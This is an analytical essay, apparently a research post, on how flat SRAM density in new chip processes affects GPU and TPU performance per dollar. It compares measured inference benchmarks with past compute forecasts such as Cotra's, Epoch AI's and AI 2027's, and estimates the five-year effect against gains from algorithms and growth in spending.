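Short supply also weakens the link between cost and price. HBM and packaging limited production in 2025, and when buyers want more GPUs than Nvidia can deliver, the price depends mainly on what they are willing to pay. The 2022 predictions assumed that a more expensive die makes the processor more expensive. That assumption is reasonable for a cheap chip with many competitors but poor for a GPU that sells for about six times its production cost.

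Margins also distort comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 1.76 for the GB200, but Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers pay the full price. If Nvidia's customers paid only the $6,400 production cost, the GB200 would score about 10.

A loss of throughput should be easier to find than a rise in die cost, because the buyer pays the full price for a slower chip. But performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, which makes up for the 5 to 11 percent penalty on a typical GPU in six weeks to three months. Over two years, Epoch AI's confidence interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.85 and 2.76 times. A range that wide could easily hide a one-time loss of 5 to 11 percent.

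### What peak throughput leaves out

Peak throughput measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. If Nvidia removed the L2 cache from a GPU and lowered the GPU's price, peak throughput per dollar would rise, even though the cores would spend much of their time waiting for data. A designer who responds to flat SRAM density by adding arithmetic units and leaving out cache can therefore improve peak throughput per dollar without making the chip more useful.

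The H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, shows that performance per dollar can be a misleading measure. The H20 scores only about a third as high as the H100 because it has 85 percent less arithmetic throughput. But it has 4 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, more than the H100, at an implied price of about $12,000. For decode, which depends mostly on bandwidth, it provides roughly 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Chinese buyers spent $4.4 billion on H20s in the first quarter of 2025, although export rules also left them few alternatives.

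The next table compares what else a dollar bought, using the prices implied by Epoch AI's figures and assuming that the GB300 has as much SRAM as the GB200.

| Amount per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak bit-operations | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Eight-bit operations | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| HBM capacity | 1.67 | 2.21 |
| SRAM capacity | 1.42 | 1.26 |
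| Compute die area | 1.37 | 1.21 |

SRAM capacity per dollar rose the least of anything on the chip, and only slightly more than die area per dollar. When the bitcell doesn't shrink, a dollar buys much more SRAM only if it buys more silicon or if SRAM takes up a larger share of that silicon. Arithmetic performance per dollar rose faster because Nvidia found ways to get more arithmetic from each square millimetre.

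### Measurements of delivered throughput

Measurements on real workloads would show whether GPUs are short of SRAM, and by these measurements GPUs have improved far more than their peak throughput implies. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index's main result, reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), is that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model completes a long task in many steps, but only 2.5 times the H100's eight-bit throughput. At the prices above, the GB300 provides about 15 times as much capacity per dollar, before the cost of the rack.

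Across the industry, agentic inference capacity also grew faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the increases at 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold in a year, respectively.

Much of the extra gain probably comes from HBM capacity. Suppose a model's weights take up 60 gigabytes on each GPU. An H100 has 20 gigabytes left for its users' KV caches, while a GB300 has 228, enough for 11 times as many users. The GB300 NVL72, a rack that closely connects 72 GPUs, can also split the weights across more GPUs, so that each holds a smaller share. Nexithon Technologies reports that each GPU in such a rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

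Other tests of agents show the same trend. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200. NVIDIA, citing data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims a cost per token up to 35 times lower than on the H100's generation. That figure is a best case, and the advantage depends heavily on how fast each user wants answers.

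SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows how much it depends on speed. The B300 and the GB300 rack ran the same large model at three speeds:

| Tokens per second for each user | B300, cost per million tokens | GB300 rack, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 111 | $0.07 | $0.03 |
| 151 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

The system that is cheaper at the two lower speeds is more expensive at the highest speed. SRAM can't explain the difference, because both systems use the same GPUs. Results also vary between models. On GLM 5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured 17 percent more throughput per chip on the GB300 than on the GB200 at 135 tokens per second per user, but the GB200's tokens were 7 percent cheaper. Based on peak bit-operations per dollar, the GB300 should have been ahead by about a third.

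Software and storage can matter as much as the choice of chip. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight B300s ran coding agents for eight hours at a time. With HBM alone, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the same session, because the GPUs had no room to keep the results. Storing those results in flash raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7.

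*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open benchmark based on coding sessions of this kind, with contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95 percent of the input in these sessions can come from stored KV caches. Those caches are far too large for on-chip SRAM, so the benchmark mainly tests HBM, storage and the links between GPUs.

Token prices are an even less direct measure of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes falling prices to algorithms and economic forces as well as more efficient hardware. It also finds that the cost of running its benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because larger models and longer reasoning used up the savings.

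Google's TPUs provide better evidence about SRAM. Ironwood has an estimated 28 megabytes of SRAM for each petaFLOPS of eight-bit throughput, about 40 percent less than the B200. If AI chips were short of SRAM, Ironwood should perform poorly. But SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports that it delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on an open model with 397 billion parameters. Ironwood's lower price could offset some lost performance, and its compiler may use SRAM better than a GPU's cache does. Still, having less SRAM per operation evidently didn't prevent it from competing.

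### The first GPUs on 3-nanometre processes

Nvidia accounted for 80 percent of spending in the last quarter of Epoch AI's data, and all of its chips in that quarter use 7-nanometre or N5-family processes. AMD's MI350X and MI355X have 3-nanometre compute dies, but the group that includes them made up only 15 percent of spending. Nvidia may have kept Blackwell on N5 partly because N3 offered too little improvement for its price. The company hasn't explained the decision in those terms, and the early supply of N3 could have mattered more.

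Rubin probably has less than half the B200's SRAM per operation, so it is the first large test of the 2022 predictions. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, August 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements on coding agents. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack, and its cost per token was up to 35 times lower.

Rubin's four-bit throughput is only 2.3 times the GB300's, and its HBM bandwidth 2.5 times. A 35-fold saving must therefore come mostly from comparing the two at a speed where the GB300 rack is very inefficient. NVIDIA (2026) also reported that Rubin led the agentic tests in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. Nexithon Technologies notes that those results depend heavily on load. A Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user, but only 804 for five requests, or 161 per user.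 These results don't suggest that a shortage of SRAM is holding Rubin back, but they don't show how fast it would be with more.

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Rubin. To keep up with 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, a GPU that arrives two years after the GB200 has to offer 2.2 times as much performance per dollar. With 3.5 times the eight-bit throughput, Rubin would do so at any price up to about $59,000. If SRAM had kept shrinking with logic, the same area might have held 5 to 11 percent more computing, and buyers could have paid another $3,000 to $6,500 for the same performance per dollar. Rubin's HBM alone would cost about $6,300 more than the B200's at 2027 prices, so even if Nvidia published Rubin's price, buyers couldn't tell from it how much flat SRAM had contributed.

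## What compute forecasts assume, and how much flat SRAM could change them

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much computing power developers will be able to afford, so forecasters have to make assumptions about how quickly chips will improve. If flat SRAM density slows that improvement and forecasters don't account for the slowdown, their forecasts are too high.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI model, using the human brain as a guide to the computing required. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the hardware figures for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Europe 2031, a scenario about European policy, has its own *Compute Forecast* (2026), which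 builds on Dean's figures. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) projects GPU performance to 2040 to assess whether data centres could drive cars remotely.

| Forecast | Method | Yearly hardware gain | When it slows | Role of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Trend with a ceiling | 32% per dollar around 2025 | Levels off at about a million times the 2020 level | None among the sources of gain that Epoch AI lists |
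| Epoch AI, 2022 | Model of transistor size and core count | 29% in the speed of top GPUs | Stops between 2027 and 2035 | Tested external memory, then left it out |
| Dean, 2025 | Trend | 35% per unit of die area, about 40% per dollar | 20% per dollar in 2027 | HBM supply; SRAM only for wafer-sized chips |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Limits on chip supply | Not separate; total capacity in gigawatts grows 2.2-fold | 1.25-fold by 2031 | HBM supply |
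| *Can the Cloud Drive?*, 2026 | Trend with a built-in slowdown | 64% in GPU speed | Falls gradually towards 10% | HBM bandwidth, with growth slowing from 31% to 7% |

Cotra's ceiling is too distant to matter for the next decade, because at one doubling every 2.5 years, chips would take until about 2070 to become a million times as cost-effective as in 2020. Epoch AI's price records show a similar rate of improvement for 32-bit operations and a faster one for recent AI chips.

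### A model built on transistor size

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to explain where the gains come from instead of only extending a trend. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two features account for 95 percent of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit operations per second, not counting the matrix units, and process size is the number in the node's name. "Cores" here are individual arithmetic units. Each streaming multiprocessor in an H100 (also called a core) contains 128 of them.

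Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also tested the size, clock speed and bandwidth of external memory. Bandwidth alone explained 80 percent of the variation, because fast GPUs tend to have fast memory. But adding all three and the GPU's own clock speed raised the explained share only from 95 to 96.8 percent. They judged that gain too small to justify a more complicated model and left memory out.

In their forecast, transistors keep shrinking until they reach a physical limit, at a median date of about 2030. After that, designers can add arithmetic units only by using fewer transistors for each one, which stops working around 2033. The fastest GPUs level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

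Flat SRAM density is a problem for this model both before and after transistors stop shrinking. While they shrink, the model predicts higher speeds at lower node numbers. Going from 5 to 3 nanometres raises the predicted speed by 22 percent for the same number of cores, even though the SRAM bitcell stayed the same size from N5 to N3E. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is not a real dimension, but found that it closely tracked actual transistor dimensions in the past.

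Once transistors stop shrinking, the model depends on the minimum number of transistors per arithmetic unit. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used in machine learning was about 2.4 million. An H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per unit, of which roughly 350,000 are in SRAM cells. If a designer reached 600,000 with the same amount of SRAM per unit, more than half of the transistors would be in SRAM. Designers would probably reach the limit before 600,000, or have to cut SRAM along with logic.

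The model also leaves out stacked dies, which could move the limit in the other direction. Its lower bound has already proved too low, since Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, can do about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. The 32-bit measure is a larger problem for AI, because the H100's matrix units could already do nearly 10¹⁵ two-byte operations per second in the year of the forecast.

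The model also does not predict prices. In comments on the version of *Predicting GPU performance* posted on the forum LessWrong, its authors wrote that they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

### What AI 2027 expected from Rubin

Dean extrapolated a yearly gain of 35 percent in performance per unit of die area and checked it against a prediction for Nvidia's Rubin. The prediction was based on three factors of improvement over the B200: 1.2 from a larger die, 1.7 from moving to a 3-nanometre process, and 1.1 from everything else. These multiply to 2.24, but Dean gave the product as about 2.4. The resulting prediction was 6 petaFLOPS on two-byte numbers, while Nvidia lists 4.

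The factor of 1.7 is close to the gain in logic density from N5 to N3, but a GPU also contains circuits that barely shrink. If analog circuits take up 20 percent of the die and SRAM shrinks as much as logic, the gain falls to 1.49. If flat SRAM takes up another 10 to 20 percent, the gain falls to between 1.33 and 1.41. Rubin's dies are also about the same size as the B200's rather than 1.2 times as large. With both corrections, Dean's method predicts 3.7 to 3.9 petaFLOPS.

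That is very close to 4, but partly by luck. Rubin's speed on eight-bit and four-bit numbers rose 3.5-fold, far more than Dean's 2.4. Nvidia evidently chose to devote its transistors to these narrow formats, so whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on the format.

SRAM density appears explicitly only in Dean's projection for Cerebras. He expected a 2027 wafer-sized chip to have 72 gigabytes of SRAM, up from 44 in the WSE-3. He based this on what he called an "optimistic" 60 percent gain in density from N2 and possibly better packaging. N2's macros turned out to be only about 10 percent denser than N5's. At that density, SRAM would have to take up about 43 percent of the wafer, instead of 29, to hold 72 gigabytes. This error hardly affects Dean's totals, because most of the chips in his forecast use HBM.

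The forecast of total computing power has also held up. Dean's figures imply that annual production grows 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's quantitative measures as a whole were advancing at 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. Chip production kept up, so hardware supply is unlikely to be the main reason for the slower progress.

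### Five years of gains with flat SRAM

To see how much flat SRAM could change such forecasts, suppose performance per dollar would otherwise grow 37 percent a year, a little faster than Cotra's rate and a little slower than Dean's. After five years, a dollar would buy 4.8 times as much computing.

Let p be the penalty per node, c the number of years between nodes and f the fraction of the penalty that the past trend already includes. The five-year gain is then:

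1.37⁵ ÷ p^(5(1 − f)/c)

The starting case assumes a new node every 2.5 years, a logic gain of 1.6 times per node and a past trend that includes no SRAM penalty. It also assumes that designers fill the reticle, so the whole package loses throughput, and that buyers bear the full loss. As calculated earlier, the penalty per node ranges from a factor of 1.02 for a chip with 4 percent SRAM to 1.16 for one with 30 percent, which is a loss of about 1 to 6 percent a year.

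The table changes one assumption at a time, and then several together.

| Assumptions | 4% SRAM | 10–20% SRAM (typical GPU) | 30% SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further penalty from SRAM | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Starting case | 4.6 | 3.9 to 4.3 | 3.6 |
| New node every 2 years | 4.6 | 3.7 to 4.2 | 3.3 |
| New node every 3 years | 4.7 | 4.1 to 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Logic gain of 1.2 per node | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.6 | 4.3 |
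| A third of the penalty already in the trend | 4.7 | 4.2 to 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Node every 3 years, logic gain of 1.2, a third in the trend | 4.8 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 4.5 |

The size of the SRAM penalty depends most on how much logic density improves per node, because flat SRAM holds a chip back only to the extent that logic improves. TSMC now promises logic gains of about 1.2x per node rather than 1.6x. This slowdown makes the SRAM penalty smaller, though it slows overall gains in performance per dollar. A new node every three years also fits TSMC's schedule from N3 to A14 better.

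The fraction of the penalty already in the trend is harder to estimate. SRAM was shrinking more slowly than logic before it stopped shrinking, as happened when Apple moved from TSMC's 7-nanometre process to N5. For a GPU with 20 percent SRAM, the penalty from the lag at that node was between a quarter and two fifths of what completely flat SRAM would have caused. Nvidia's gains from the P100 to the GB300 include this node change, so a trend fitted to them includes part of the penalty.

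The last row is therefore the most realistic. In that row, a typical GPU loses 0.4 to 0.8 percent a year. After five years, this delays a given level of performance per dollar by one to two months. In the starting case, the delay is four to eight months for a typical GPU and eleven months for the chip with 30 percent SRAM. If the bitcell shrinks in A14 as reported, even the last row is too pessimistic.

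Uncertainty about the trend itself is much larger. Cotra's rate of 32 percent a year gives a fourfold gain over five years, while the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025 gives a 7.3-fold gain. The confidence interval around Epoch AI's measurement corresponds to a five-year gain of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold.

These figures apply to chips that customers buy for their arithmetic. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a single trend line no longer works now that some chips, such as Groq's and Cerebras's, use on-chip SRAM where others use HBM. For example, total HBM bandwidth shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year, but that figure excludes Groq's LPUs. Operators buy an SRAM-based chip largely for how much fast memory it holds, and each megabyte now costs more on a newer node. For these chips, the loss could exceed even the losses in the 30 percent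 column.

### Whether other improvements can keep up

The calculation assumes that everything else continues on trend, and people who extrapolate trends would object to subtracting a penalty at all. A long trend already reflects many obstacles and the improvements engineers found to get around them. Counting a new obstacle but not the next improvement, which is still unknown, would make the forecast too low.

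The history supports this argument. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown by about 50 percent a year over six decades. GPU clock speeds have barely risen for many years, but performance has kept growing because designers have added cores. More recently, a reader of *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the forum version of Epoch AI's price study, warned that the trend might soon stall because analysts expected transistors to cost more on TSMC's 3-nanometre process than on its 5-nanometre one. By the estimates given earlier, SRAM did become more expensive, but logic became cheaper. Meanwhile, Nvidia roughly doubled performance per dollar while staying on N5.

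But the trend was less steady than a six-decade average suggests. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's report as describing a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s and every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Annual growth therefore fell from at least 41 percent to between 19 and 26 percent. The industry kept improving after an obstacle, but much more slowly for a decade. A forecaster could justify either rate by choosing which period to extrapolate from.

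Engineers can also point out that the improvements behind the recent trend are finite. Number formats have already been halved three times, from 32 bits to four. They can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit, and accuracy would probably suffer well before then. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls it implausible that such gains could continue, and finds that mixing number formats in one trend nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

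*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) shows how much compute forecasts depend on number formats continuing to narrow. The price of a two-byte operation fell 30 percent a year, while a price series that switches to narrower formats as they appear fell 41 percent a year. Over five years, a dollar buys 5.9 times as much computing at the slower rate and 14 times as much at the faster one. If formats stopped narrowing, the five-year gain would shrink by a factor of 2.4. Flat SRAM reduces the gain by a factor of 1.35 in the 30 percent column of the starting case, and by a factor of 1.02 to 1.04 for a typical GPU under the realistic assumptions.

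Larger packages have limits too. The GB200's second die made computing cheaper mainly because Nvidia accepted a lower markup, and it can't keep cutting prices once they reach the cost of production.

*Can the Cloud Drive?* is one of the few forecasts that build in such limits. It starts with GPU speed growing 64 percent a year, the rate from the A100 to the B300, and assumes that growth slows toward 10 percent a year, with the gap halving every 4.6 years. GPUs then become about 7 times as fast by 2030 and 56 times as fast by 2040. However, the long-run rates are assumptions, and the paper's only justification for them is that semiconductor scaling is maturing, so a simple slowdown like this can be as arbitrary as a forecast that continues the current trend.

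The engineers' argument is stronger for the 2030s, when density, number formats and markups could all stop making compute cheaper within a few years of each other. Flat SRAM would probably have a larger effect then than the table suggests. Once number formats stop getting narrower, designers could no longer fit more values in the same SRAM, so they would have to give SRAM a larger share of the die or accept more traffic to HBM. But for the next five years, SRAM density is a small part of the engineers' case, and a forecaster who worries about limits should model number formats first.

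### Compared with software and spending

Hardware is also only one reason that AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token, which accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many more tokens. It included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

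To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep markups low. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware part of their estimate at about 1.3 a year and, for one science benchmark, the algorithmic part at 3.22 (90 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75).

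The next table compares the SRAM penalty with these factors and with the growth in spending. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Publications* page of November 2026.

| What changes | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times lower |
| Contribution of algorithms | about 3 |
| Contribution of hardware | about 1.3 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 |
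| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 |
| Loss from flat SRAM, 30% SRAM, starting case | 1.06 |
| Loss from flat SRAM, typical GPU, realistic case | 1.004 to 1.008 |

Even a loss of 6 percent a year would only turn a fivefold fall in price into a 4.7-fold one. But the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on the science benchmark and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Hardware accounts for about half of that smaller fall, so slower hardware progress would matter more to people who use AI for tasks that older models could already do.

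Developers at the frontier use up the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Developers have increased their computing power mostly by spending more. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year, while price-performance improved only 1.39-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. At that rate, spending grows 11 percent in five weeks, enough to offset the highest penalty per node for a typical GPU.

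Spending cannot triple every year for long, and money may stop being the main constraint. Dean expects limits on wafer production to slow the growth in chip output after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Europe 2031 likewise forecasts that total capacity will grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips. If AI companies are already buying every wafer they can get, they can't make up for flat SRAM by buying more chips. If GPUs then did 5 percent less computing per square millimetre, the industry would add about 5 percent less new computing power.
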